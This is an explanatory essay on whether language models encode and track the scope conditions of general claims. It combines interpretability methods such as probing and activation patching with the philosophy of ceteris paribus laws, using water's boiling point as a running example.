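# Whether language models represent the conditions under which their claims hold

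## What scope conditions are and what representing one would require

A scope condition is something that must be true for a general claim to hold. For example, the claim that water boils at 100 °C holds at sea-level air pressure, and the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure holds for patients like those in its trials. People often leave such conditions out. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from what people have written, so they learn many general claims without their conditions. Researchers disagree about how much of this missing information the models recover, including whether they encode the conditions at all, whether they track scope by applying a claim where its conditions hold and withholding it where they fail, and whether they mention a condition to a reader who needs to know it.

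### One claim and its conditions

"Water boils at 100 °C" is about as secure as everyday science gets, and it is false in La Paz. A liquid boils when its vapour pressure (the pressure of the vapour in balance with the liquid) equals the pressure of the surroundings. For water at 100 °C the vapour pressure is 101.3 kilopascals (kPa), which is also the standard air pressure at sea level. At roughly 3,000 metres the air presses with only about 70 kPa, so water gets there sooner. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation tells us how much sooner:

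ln(P₂/P₁) = −(L/R) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

Here L is the heat needed to vaporise one mole of water, about 40,700 joules, R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvins. With 101.3 kPa and 373.15 K for sea level and 70 kPa for the mountain, the left side is −0.37, so 1/T₂ is about 0.002755. This gives a boiling point T₂ of about 363 K, or 90 °C, so a cook at that altitude who relies on the textbook sentence will undercook potatoes.

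Adding "at 101.3 kPa" accounts for the mountain, but the boiling point also depends on other conditions. Dissolving 58 grams of table salt in a kilogram of water raises it by about 1 °C. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang recounts in *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (2007) that in the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found water boiling at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and at exactly 100 °C in a metal one. Around 1770, Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a bottle of water to remove its dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled off explosively, an example of superheating, in which a liquid stays liquid above its usual boiling temperature. When Chang repeated these experiments with modern equipment, the temperatures in different vessels spanned a range of 3 °C, and water with its dissolved air removed reached 108 to 109 °C.

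The ordinary claim about what happens to water in a pot needs conditions even if the boiling point is defined as the temperature at which water's vapor pressure equals the surrounding pressure. A physicist may reply, it seems rightly, that superheating doesn't change the boiling point in this sense, only the temperature at which bubbling starts. Hardly anyone notices the conditions on the ordinary claim. *Why don't we all know about the variations?*, a companion note to Chang's essay, attributes this to habit, since people nearly always boil water in broad vessels with strong heat from below.

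For many claims, it is probably impossible to list every condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) gives "birds can fly" as a case where any finite list of exclusions still leaves exceptions.

"Birds can fly" and "water boils at 100 °C" also share a grammatical form. Neither contains "all", "most" or "some". Linguists call such sentences generics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* offers a simple test for them, which is that a generic cannot answer a "how many" question. For example, "ravens are black" does not answer "how many ravens are black?", though "most ravens are black" does. Many generics tolerate exceptions, so an albino raven does not refute "ravens are black". *Generic Generalizations in Science* argues that many of the statements philosophers have treated as laws with an unspoken "other things being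 equal" are really generics. Generics are awkward for a reader or a model because their wording allows for exceptions without indicating which cases are exceptions.

### Scope and confidence

Conditions and doubts both make a claim weaker, but a condition limits where the claim is true, while a doubt shows that the speaker is unsure of it. In "Water probably boils at 100 °C," the word "probably" expresses doubt. Someone who says "Water boils at 100 °C when the pressure is 101.3 kPa" has added a condition and may be entirely certain of the claim. Conversely, a physicist can be quite unsure whether protons decay, although the claim, if true, holds for protons everywhere.

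A model can be well calibrated without tracking the conditions under which its answers hold. Suppose that 95 of every 100 questions about the boiling point of water come from kitchens at sea level and five come from a mountain hut, where the pressure is 70 kPa and water boils at about 90 °C. One model answers "100 °C" to every question with 95 per cent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, but it ignores pressure. Another model answers "100 °C" to the kitchens and "90 °C" to the hut, with near certainty each time. It is just as well calibrated, and its answers change with pressure. Because both models have the same calibration, distinguishing them requires checking their answers to the questions from the hut.

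Hedges such as "may" and "probably" weaken commitment to a claim without specifying the circumstances in which it holds. A model could therefore hedge every sentence it writes without stating any conditions.

Scope and confidence overlap when someone doesn't know whether a condition holds. Someone who has no idea where a pot of water is has good reason to say it "probably" boils at 100 °C, because it may not be near sea level. That doubt should vanish once they learn the altitude. If it stays the same whatever the altitude, it has some other source.

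### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, an algorithm feeds it text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. This procedure does not explicitly require the model to represent conditions, but the model lowers its error by continuing "water boils at" with "100" and "at the summit camp, water boiled at" with a smaller number. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by adjusting the weights further on narrower data or towards a different goal, such as following instructions. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that researchers may want to explain a model's performance on tasks for which nobody optimised it. Tracking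 air pressure would be one such task.

In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed while the prompt varies. The model can recall from its weights that water boils at 100 °C, but it has to get the pot's altitude from the prompt. To track the claim's scope, it must use the altitude to determine whether the figure applies.

A language model can represent a scope condition only in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a long vector of these numbers, which a stack of layers updates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the vector as a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Attention modules move information between token positions, while multi-layer perceptrons transform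 the information and often retrieve facts. If the word "summit" at the start of a prompt changes a number at the end, some activation must carry the difference, and researchers can look for it.

To test whether a model represents a property, researchers most often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the model's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector h by a learned matrix W, adds a constant b and converts the result into a prediction. To build one for air pressure, a researcher might write several hundred prompts, half set at sea level and half on mountains, and record h at a chosen layer for each. The researcher then fits W and b on some of the prompts and counts how many of the rest the probe classifies correctly.

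Activation patching goes further, because it interferes with the computation. The researcher runs the model on a mountain prompt and saves the activation at one layer and one token. Then comes a run on a sea-level prompt, with the saved activation written over the one in the same place, after which the remaining layers finish their work. If the answer drops from 100 towards 90, the copied state affects the answer. One can also delete instead of copying. Amnesic probing takes the direction w that a probe has learned and removes the part of the activation that lies along it:

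h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model does worse with h̃ in place of h, the deleted information was probably doing something.

### Four tests

People in machine learning call almost any internal state a "representation", but philosophers require more. Harding sets three criteria: a pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Applying these ideas to scope conditions, and adding one requirement that neither philosopher makes, gives four increasingly strong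 tests.

1. Reading: a probe can recover the condition from the activations.
2. Intervention: changing that internal state changes the answer, in the direction that the condition predicts.
3. Transfer: the behaviour extends to conditions and claims that the model has not seen together.
4. Statement: the model states the condition without a prompt to do so.

Barez and colleagues list several uninteresting reasons a model can pass the reading test. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property. For example, mountain prompts contain words like "snow" and "climbers", so a classifier can separate them from kitchen prompts without any information about air pressure. A very flexible probe can fit noise, so researchers also train the probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Even when the information is present,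 later layers may not use it.

Experiments have found that last possibility several times. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials on which a model had answered incorrectly. In one setting with about 50 candidate answers, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear method could recover a concept's parent category in all four models it examined. The directions identified by the method also had a fair amount of control over the words predicted by two Llama models, but often had little in Qwen3 14B.

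Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a probe for truth in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into thousands of component features and ranked these by how closely each lined up with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" output was to each. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Deleting features from the overlap flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. The result is not evidence against probes in general, because it covers one model and one probe, and the probe's direction as a whole did have a causal effect. But it shows that a researcher cannot tell from a probe's weights which parts of the activation affect the model's answers.

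A state can also affect the answer where a probe reads almost nothing, so the tests are not strictly ordered from weaker to stronger. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for image models that count objects. Patching some middle-layer activations changed the count, although probes recovered little about it there. Final-layer activations that probes read well had no effect when patched. A failed intervention is also only weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information, because the model may hold it in two places, so that removing one copy changes nothing (a point made by Yetman and by Barez and colleagues).

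Interventions can also change more than the intended condition. Copying a whole activation from a prompt about a summit transfers information about cold, snow and climbers along with low pressure. Harding therefore requires that an intervention leave information about other properties unchanged, which is hard to achieve exactly. Her third criterion helps diagnose mistakes. When a model answers "100 °C" for a mountain hut, it may have no internal state for pressure, or it may have one wrongly set to sea level. A researcher can correct the state only in the second case, and if the answer then improves, the model had misrepresented the condition.

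A model that passes the intervention test for water and altitude may still have learned only a table of altitudes and boiling points, like those in cookbooks. Yetman compares this to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so doesn't include 13 × 12. A crude rule such as "mountain, so subtract ten" would also work in some cases but fail for a pressure cooker. The transfer test is to ask the model for the boiling point of, say, alcohol at 70 kPa, or of water on an invented planet with an atmosphere of 40 kPa. The test is hard to apply in practice because researchers can seldom be certain what was in a large model's training data.

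Researchers can be certain what the training data contained when they train small models themselves. Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. With a quarter of the possible games missing from its training data, it still chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on a standard test set. Nanda and colleagues later used a linear probe to read the state of each square from the model's activations. When they changed that state for single squares, the predicted moves changed to match. The model therefore does well on the reading, intervention and transfer tests for the state of the board, but it cannot pass the statement test because it can only produce moves.

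Yetman explicitly says that a system need not have introspective access to what it represents. A chatbot, unlike Othello-GPT, can describe such conditions in words, but it might correctly adjust its answers for air pressure without ever mentioning it. A cook in Amsterdam doesn't need to hear how cooking differs in La Paz, so the omission counts against the model only when the reader might be somewhere with a different air pressure.

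Even recognising a mismatch on request seems to be hard for smaller models. *MisleadQA* (2026) asked six open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, whether passages applied to the questions paired with them. When a passage's scope did not fit the question, the models wrongly answered "applicable" in 401 of 1,200 judgments and "cannot determine" in another 50. Gemma-3-12B wrongly answered "applicable" 6 times in 200, Qwen3-14B 21 times, and a compressed version of Qwen3-32B 109 times, so larger models were not always more accurate. All six are modest systems by the standards of late 2026. The statement test is harder than this task because nobody tells the model to consider scope.

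A model can also pass the statement test and fail the others. In many textbooks, "at standard pressure" follows "water boils at 100 °C", so a model can reproduce the phrase just because the words often appear together, and still answer "100 °C" for the hut. A stated condition is evidence of scope-tracking only if the model's answers change when the condition changes.

There are three main views of how well language models can represent scope conditions. The first is that models learn scope from text, because keeping track of conditions helps them predict the next token in many different settings. The second is that models have little chance to learn scope from text, because writers rarely state the conditions their readers take for granted. The third is that scope requires a mechanism besides next-token prediction, which checks whether a claim's conditions hold before the model applies the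 claim.

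## The philosophical debate over laws that hold other things being equal

We can check whether a language model represents a claim's scope only if there is a fact about what that scope is. Philosophers of science have argued over this for decades, mostly about laws of nature. Traditionally they took a law to be a true statement without exceptions, such as Newton's second law of motion. Such statements are rare outside physics. A lack of vitamin C doesn't always cause scurvy, and rising demand doesn't always raise prices, but doctors and economists still use both generalizations to explain and predict. Many philosophers therefore read them as laws with a ceteris paribus clause, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Economists used the phrase first. In 1662 William Petty wrote that if new mines made silver twice as easy to get, corn at ten shillings a bushel would be as cheap as it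 had been at five, "caeteris paribus".

### Kinds of clause

The phrase "other things being equal" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two distinctions proposed by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, one of which separates comparative clauses from exclusive ones. A comparative clause requires other factors to stay constant. "Other things being equal, a driver with more alcohol in the blood is more likely to crash" compares two situations that differ in alcohol and agree in everything the alcohol does not itself affect. The condition of the road hardly matters as long as it is the same in both. An exclusive clause requires disturbing factors to be absent. "Other things being equal, planets move in ellipses" holds only if no significant force besides the Sun's gravity acts on the planet. A second large force would disturb the ellipse even if it stayed constant. The philosopher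 Nancy Cartwright prefers to translate this use as "other things being right". The economic law relating demand to prices needs both clauses, since supply has to stay constant and the government must not have frozen prices.

Comparative clauses are less problematic because an experimenter can test them without knowing what the other things are. For example, she can divide her subjects into two groups at random, give one group alcohol, put everyone in a driving simulator and count the crashes. Random assignment spreads the other factors, including those nobody has thought of, about evenly over the two groups. In *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws* (2014), Schurz adds that the two readings differ in logical form. "All others being equal" covers every setting of the other factors, while "all others being right" requires only that the generalization hold at some setting. The second reading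 makes a much weaker claim, which causes most of the problems in the literature.

Schurz also distinguishes exclusive clauses by whether anyone could write them out in full. A clause is definite if a stated condition C can replace it, so that "As are Bs, other things being equal" becomes "everything that is both A and C is B". It is indefinite if no finite condition can replace it, as with "birds can fly".

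It is not always obvious whether a law's list of conditions ends. In 1993 the philosopher Marc Lange offered the law of thermal expansion, under which a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, as a case where it never does. The law fails if someone is hammering on one end of the bar, if a rigid case encloses it, and so on. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, reply that the list is endless only in a language that avoids the terms of physics. A physicist can replace it with one condition, that no external stresses act on the bar's boundary. They call such clauses lazy, because the speaker could have spelled them out. (Even with that condition the law is only approximate, because the rate of expansion itself changes with temperature.) Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, concedes that the example does not serve his purposes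 if they are right about what kind of law it is. So whether a claim has a finite list of conditions can depend on the vocabulary used to write the list.

### False or empty

Indefinite clauses face a dilemma that Lange formulated in 1993 and credited to the philosopher Carl Hempel. If someone says that birds can fly and means it strictly, a single penguin refutes the claim, and no finite list of exclusions will rescue it. If the speaker instead adds "if nothing interferes", we need to know what counts as interference. If anything that keeps a bird on the ground counts, the claim amounts to "birds can fly, except for those that cannot", and no observation could refute that claim or the same claim about any other animal.

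Lange illustrates the second horn with a runner, Jones, who says he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. When he fails, he explains that he meant except on a muddy track, or with an injured leg, or something like that. When he fails again, fit and on a good track, he alleges that racing on the third Sunday in March is relevantly similar to racing on mud, and by then he is no longer claiming anything.

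Hempel may have had a different problem in mind. Earman and colleagues point out that his 1988 paper on "provisos" mainly concerned the application of a theory to a particular case. An astronomer who predicts the planets' orbits from Newton's laws assumes that no other large masses are nearby and that no strong forces besides gravity act on the planets. If that assumption is false, the prediction fails, but the failure is not an exception to the law of gravitation. Similarly, a cook who knows exactly how boiling depends on pressure may still undercook the potatoes because she is wrong about the altitude.

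### Filling in the conditions

One response is that the missing conditions exist, but the science that uses the law has no words for them. The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor proposed this for psychology. For example, people generally try the action they believe is the best way to get what they want. This generalization fails for a man who has a stroke on his way to the fridge, and describing his burst blood vessel takes terms from neurology that psychology lacks.

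Fodor defined the idea precisely using what he called completers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces several revisions of his definition. A psychological state A can have many different physical realizers, R. A factor C completes R with respect to an outcome B if R and C together guarantee B and neither guarantees it alone. On the simplest version, "A leads to B, other things being equal" is true if every realizer of A has a completer. Stephen Schiffer objected that very different brain states could realize the same desire, and that it is very unlikely that they all have completers. Fodor then allowed a realizer to lack a completer for one law as long as it had completers for many other laws about A. Peter Mott offered as a counterexample the false law that thirsty people eat salt, other things being equal. Fodor's revised definition would count it as true because thirst appears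 in many accepted laws.

A further condition can block the salt example, but the ease of finding completers is harder to fix. James Woodward showed that on Fodor's account "all charged particles accelerate at n metres per second squared" is a true law for any n, since some combination of forces will produce that acceleration. By the same reasoning, "water boils at 50 °C, other things being equal" is true, because water does boil at that temperature at a pressure of about 12 kPa. In *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, Keil makes the related complaint that requiring a completer to exist is quite different from specifying it.

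Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compare the "other things being equal" clause to a cheque. Whoever asserts the law promises that, for every exception, some independent factor explains why the law failed. There must be evidence for that factor other than the failure itself. An economist who blames a price freeze can point to the decree. Jones fails this test when he blames the third Sunday in March, because his only evidence is his slow time. The law must also explain at least something. This is a sensible rule for arguing about exceptions.

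Pietroski and Rey's condition is too permissive as a test of which laws are true. John Earman and John Roberts applied it to "spherical bodies conduct electricity". Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and a chemist can establish that structure without testing for conductivity. The claim therefore passes the test, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting. Earman and colleagues make the same point with "white substances are safe for human consumption". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schurz proved more generally that the condition for "As are Bs" comes to little more than the assumption that, for each A, some identifiable cause determines whether it is a B. This assumption doesn't connect A with B, and it is false for random processes such as radioactive decay.

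### The sceptics

Schiffer concluded that sciences such as psychology have no genuine laws of their own. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, likewise found no persuasive account of what would make a ceteris paribus law true or what keeps it from being trivial. They deny that fundamental physics has any ceteris paribus laws. Three years later, they and Sheldon Smith put more weight on testing.

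From a law that Fs are Gs, other things being equal, we can't infer whether a particular F is a G, or even how likely it is to be one, because other things may not be equal and the law doesn't specify how often they are. A scientist can add the assumption that they are equal in this case. If she can check that assumption, she can write it into the law, which then becomes strict and no longer needs the clause. If she can't, her prediction rests on an untestable assumption. Finding that most Fs are Gs in some large population doesn't help either, because it confirms a precise statistical claim about that population rather than the vaguer law.

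Earman and colleagues think such statements have a use. An oncologist who says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, can explain that she means smokers get lung cancer at higher rates than non-smokers, and compounds from tobacco smoke make normal cells cancerous in the laboratory. On their view, her sentence states these findings briefly and imprecisely, and there is no additional law for the findings to support.

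The argument is strong against clauses that are both exclusive and indefinite, but weaker against comparative ones, which randomized experiments can test. Glymour, in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, replies that investigators can verify or refute at least some of these claims "in the limit", meaning that a method can settle on the right answer as data accumulate, even if nobody can tell when it has done so.

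Lange replies that no statement is as explicit as the sceptics would like. His example is the law of definite proportions, the law that any compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception, because chromium atoms replace aluminium atoms at random, and the amount of chromium per unit of oxygen can differ fivefold between samples. So is polyoxyethylene, because its chain molecules vary in length. A chemist might begin with "unless the compound is like ruby or polyoxyethylene, or something like that" and later tidy this up as "unless it is a network solid or a polymer". But DNA isn't a network solid, because it comes in separate molecules, and strictly it isn't a polymer, because its repeated units are not all the same. Its proportions still vary for much the same reasons as those of ruby and polyoxyethylene, so only the first, vaguer clause covers it.

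Lange argues that both versions get their meaning from an understanding among chemists of which similarities count. Chemists can give reasons for calling a factor disturbing without first checking whether the law failed, and Jones cannot. Lange seems right that explicitness is a matter of degree, but his defence only covers clauses backed by such an understanding, and the sceptics can fairly ask how many are.

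### Laws that survive changes

Lange bases his account of a law's scope on what people use the law for. Boyle's law states that the pressure of a gas times its volume is constant. Its discoverers did not know that the molecules' size, their attraction to one another and their adhesion to the container all cause small departures from it, so their "other things being equal" clause can't have meant "provided the gas is ideal in these respects". According to Lange, the clause covered the disturbing influences they recognised, and limited the law to fairly low pressures, fairly high temperatures and purposes that tolerate some error. Within those limits the law is reliable, meaning its conclusions are close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand.

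To separate laws from accidental truths, Lange asks what would remain reliable if things had been different. He calls a set of generalizations stable for a science if all its members remain reliable under every supposition that interests the science and is consistent with the set. Island biogeographers, for example, have proposed that the number of species on an island, S, depends on its area, A:

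S = cAᶻ

The constants c and z differ between groups of islands and kinds of animal. With z at 0.3, a typical value, an island half the size of Montserrat would have about a fifth fewer species. Biogeographers want the law to hold for such a hypothetical island. They aren't concerned with whether it would hold if the Earth had lacked a magnetic field, in which case cosmic rays might have prevented life and S would be zero everywhere. The law would still hold under some physically impossible changes. For example, if birds had organs that slightly weakened gravity's pull, the law would hold because small islands would still be small targets for birds blown off course.

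Critics have objected that whether a law would still have held depends on the context in which someone asks. Lange's account also risks circularity, because philosophers usually appeal to laws to decide what would have happened. He avoids the circle by treating facts about what would have happened as basic, which is a large assumption.

Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock start from experiments instead. An intervention, in their sense, sets one variable to a new value and changes other variables only through its effects. A generalization is invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it mentions, and the more values it holds for, the more invariant it is. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws*, applies this to the logistic equation, which ecologists use to predict how fast a population of n animals grows:

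dn/dt = rn(1 − n/K)

Here r is the growth rate per animal when there is no competition for resources, and K is the largest population the habitat can sustain. If r is 0.5 a year and K is 1,000, a population of 100 grows by 45 animals a year. If an ecologist releases 400 more, the equation predicts growth of 125 a year, and if the population does grow at that rate, the equation still holds after the intervention. A flood that drowns half the animals would make its prediction wrong, but this failure does not count against the equation's invariance because the equation has no variable for floods. Lange objects that the minimum standard, that a generalization hold for two values of a variable, is too low to tell laws from accidents.

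Some exceptions involve no interference. The second law of thermodynamics implies that an ice cube in a glass of hot water melts. It is physically possible, though extremely unlikely, for the molecules to move in a way that makes the cube grow and the water get hotter. This could happen even in a perfectly isolated glass, so no list of outside disturbances would exclude such cases. Fenton-Glynn calls laws with such exceptions *minutis rectis* ("the details being right") laws, and argues that they are harder to defend than ceteris paribus laws. The difficulty is that the ecologist cannot add animals without also changing where the animals are, and a few rare arrangements would lead the population to shrink.

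### Tendencies and normal cases

John Stuart Mill thought that a mature science has no exceptions. A rising balloon does not violate the law that heavy bodies tend to fall, because it has that tendency too, but the air overcomes it. Cartwright developed this idea to explain why scientists study ideal conditions that rarely occur. When nothing else is acting, a factor displays its capacity clearly, and it keeps that capacity when other factors are acting too. In Andreas Hüttemann's simple version, a law attributes a disposition to a kind of system and is true if such systems have it. Keil notes that statements about dispositions need no hedge, since they remain true when something prevents the disposition from showing. Kistler (2020), in *Laws, Exceptions and Dispositions*, also treats laws as strict and attributes exceptions to the dispositions that laws give rise to, which may appear in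 an unusual way or not at all.

Reading laws as claims about dispositions tends to bring the clause back. Peter Lipton pointed out that to say which disposition a thing has, one must say in what circumstances it would show, and these are the circumstances the clause was supposed to cover. Earman and Roberts objected that a tendency which may or may not prevail does not explain what actually happens. Mechanics has a good answer, because physicists know how to add forces together. It is much less clear that psychology or economics has a comparable method. Cartwright also argues that only capacities make sense of experimental practice, such as generalizing from a few gyroscopes in orbit to a law about all spinning bodies. Earman and colleagues reply, convincingly, that someone who believes only in regularities can generalize in the same way, using other regularities as background.

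A different approach takes the clause to mean "normally". For Schurz, "birds normally fly" implies that most birds fly. He argues that normality and frequency should go together in the life sciences because organisms regulate themselves to stay in certain states, and they would have died out if they had not been in those states most of the time. Normal birds are therefore common, unlike the ideal planet, which is an abstraction that no one will ever observe. Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, gives an example that counts against the link with frequency, although he uses it for another purpose. "Sperm fertilize eggs" is a good generalization even though hardly any sperm fertilize an egg.

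Wolfgang Spohn explains normality through what a rational person expects. He sorts possible situations into ranks, with normal ones in rank 0, exceptions in rank 1, exceptions to those exceptions in rank 2, and so on. A law holds under normal conditions if it is true throughout rank 0. Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, holds for carefully made springs that nobody overstretches, and people relied on it in spring balances long before physicists had worked out most of the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rank-0 situations may have nothing in common that anyone could put into words, except that the law holds in them. In Spohn's account, scope also depends on the believer, so a physicist and a shopkeeper who expect different things of springs may give the same sentence a different scope. Both Schurz's and Spohn's accounts can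 be expressed in formal logics in which an exception cancels a conclusion.

### A scope the speaker cannot state

Lange thinks the meaning of an "other things being equal" clause depends on what scientists understand by it, and Spohn thinks it depends on what they expect. Michael Strevens thinks it depends on neither. He considers generalizations about the effects of a causal mechanism, such as "printing money causes inflation". Such mechanisms can fail in many ways. For instance, people may hoard the new banknotes in mattresses. No economist has a full list of the possible failures, which would be enormously long. Strevens nevertheless thinks that an economist who adds "other things being equal" excludes them all.

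Strevens proposes that the hedged claim "Fs are G" means roughly that, when conditions O hold, F brings about G by way of the target mechanism, which is the mechanism the speaker has in mind. O requires that the mechanism's enabling conditions are present, that nothing interferes with it, and that nothing later undoes its effect. A dog that has lost a leg is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that dogs have four legs. The speaker need not know what O includes. Strevens calls such conditions opaque and compares them to the word "gold", which refers to the element with atomic number 79 even when used by people who have never heard of atoms.

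He imagines biologists who test whether ravens are black and find a population of gray ones that seem healthy. They conclude that the hypothesis is false. Decades later they discover that an industrial pollutant in the area blocks a metabolic pathway and stops the plumage from darkening. They would then say that the gray ravens had been as irrelevant to the hypothesis as bleached ravens. If so, the original hypothesis already excluded ravens affected by the pollutant, even though nobody could have named the pollutant when the hypothesis was tested.

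Astronomy supplies a more realistic case. In 1912 Henrietta Leavitt reported on 25 stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud whose brightness rose and fell in a regular pattern, and found that the brighter ones took longer to complete a cycle. In a modern version, the absolute magnitude M of these stars, called Cepheids, depends on the period P:

M = −2.81 log P − 1.43

Lower magnitudes mean brighter stars, so a Cepheid with ten times the period is about 13 times as bright. Leavitt did not know why the stars varied. When astronomers later found similar stars that did not fit the formula, and learned that a somewhat different mechanism made them vary, they classed them as a new kind of variable star and kept the formula. Strevens admits that he simplifies the history, but astronomers did separate type II Cepheids from the classical ones in roughly this way.

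For this to work, ignorant speakers must be able to pick out a definite mechanism. Leavitt could do this, in effect, by pointing, because her claim concerned whatever made those stars vary. Strevens says such pointing requires a clear group of examples, a single mechanism at work in nearly all of them, and a fact about which other cases share it, whether or not anyone knows that fact. He counts two cases as sharing a mechanism if they have the same causal explanation. Cepheids differ in size and in the details of their composition, but these differences don't help explain why their brightness follows the formula.

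The proposal avoids triviality better than completers do. "Ravens are black" could have turned out false, for example if the black ravens had been suffering from a disease and healthy ones were gray. A harder case is Phillips's hypothesis, the post-war economists' belief that higher inflation brings lower unemployment. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together. Strevens denies that a ceteris paribus clause could rescue the hypothesis, even though a mechanism does produce the trade-off as long as people's expectations about inflation stay constant. In his view, economists meant the mechanisms actually driving Western economies, in which expectations changed easily, and what the hypothesis implied about those mechanisms was false.

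Such claims sometimes fail to pick out a single mechanism. Physicians who asserted that diabetes causes high blood sugar, before anyone had separated type 1 from type 2, were referring to two mechanisms with different conditions. Strevens thinks their claim was imprecise but still useful. Victorian doctors who asserted that "hysteria" causes insomnia were not referring to any particular mechanism, because their patients' symptoms had many unrelated causes. Their claim therefore didn't specify any conditions, and Strevens regards it as defective rather than false.

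Strevens's account depends heavily on the assumption that there are objective facts about which explanation is correct, and he also assumes that his mechanisms are deterministic. If he is right, though, someone can make a claim with a definite scope without knowing that scope. Leavitt's formula excluded certain stars before any astronomer could have known to exclude them, and an astronomer who applied it to one of those stars would have been wrong with no way of noticing.

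### What a thinker would need

These accounts are about laws, but each suggests what a person or a language model would need in order to represent the scope of a claim. The example "Water boils at 100 °C" shows how different these requirements are.

If scope is a set of missing conditions, a thinker who represents it has the list of those conditions. For the claim that water boils at 100 °C, a list of everyday exceptions would have no clear end. It would include La Paz, a summit camp, a pressure cooker and an unpressurised aircraft. In terms of physics, the list is only pure water at 101.3 kPa, plus something for the bubbles to form on if the claim is about when a pot starts to bubble. A thinker could know the first list as a hundred separate facts and still not know whether the claim holds at a place that isn't on it. Fodor's version requires less, since the completers only have to exist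 and nobody has to know them. Pietroski and Rey's version requires a thinker to be able to explain exceptions. When a pot boils at 90 °C, the thinker should be able to find an independent reason, such as a barometer reading.

For Lange, and for Woodward and Hitchcock, a thinker needs to know which changes in conditions leave the claim true. Water still boils at 100 °C over a bigger flame or when there is twice as much of it, but not at 3,000 metres. An ordinary change in the weather shifts the air pressure by 2 or 3 kPa and the boiling point by less than 1 °C. On Lange's account, a cook can treat the claim as still holding after such a change, but a technician calibrating a thermometer cannot. Woodward and Hitchcock would probably prefer a claim that includes pressure, such as the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which stays accurate over a wide range of pressures. That range is limited because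 water has a boiling point only between about 0.6 kPa, below which it cannot stay liquid, and about 22,000 kPa, above which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. This kind of requirement is the easiest to test experimentally, because a researcher can vary the conditions in a prompt and see where the answer changes.

On the dispositional view, water in a mountain hut still has the disposition to boil at 100 °C when the pressure is 101.3 kPa, even though the pressure in the hut is lower. Since the description of the disposition includes the condition, the thinker again needs the list of conditions, as well as a way to combine influences. For example, the altitude lowers the boiling point by about 10 °C and 58 grams of salt per kilogram of water raise it by about 1 °C, so salted water in the hut boils at roughly 91 °C.

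Normality requires a ranking of cases. On Schurz's reading, the thinker needs to know that most water that people boil boils close to 100 °C, which depends on where people boil it. His evolutionary argument gives no support here, because water is not a product of natural selection. On Spohn's reading, a kitchen near sea level has rank 0, the hut has rank 1, and a pressure cooker in the hut, where the water gets well above 100 °C, has rank 2. A thinker with this ranking assumes 100 °C by default, switches to 90 °C when it hears about the hut, and switches again when it hears about the cooker, all without needing to know why the temperature changes.

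Strevens requires very little for a claim to have a scope, but a thinker that represents the scope would have to grasp the mechanism. For water, that means the balance between vapour pressure and outside pressure, plus the little air or rough surface that bubbles need to form. Anyone who understands this can work out what will happen in the hut, in the cooker and in De Luc's bottle of airless water. On Strevens's account, an eighteenth-century cook's claim that water boils at 100 °C may well have excluded De Luc's bottle, although she had never heard of superheating. It is less clear whether her claim excluded the hut. If she meant whatever goes on in kettles like hers, then the air pressure at home is one of the operating conditions and the hut is outside the claim's scope. If she meant boiling in general, the mechanism also works in the hut and produces boiling at 90 °C, so her claim is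 false in the same way as Phillips's.

If the sceptics are right, some claims have no determinate scope for a thinker to represent. "Birds can fly" would then stand for a large body of findings about which birds fly and why the others can't. A researcher could test whether a model has those findings, but it would be a mistake to look inside the model for a boundary that the claim lacks. The claim about boiling water does not have this problem, because its clause is merely lazy by the sceptics' own standard. The missing conditions can be stated, and anyone who specifies the pressure and the water's purity can test the claim with a thermometer.

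## The view that models learn scope from text

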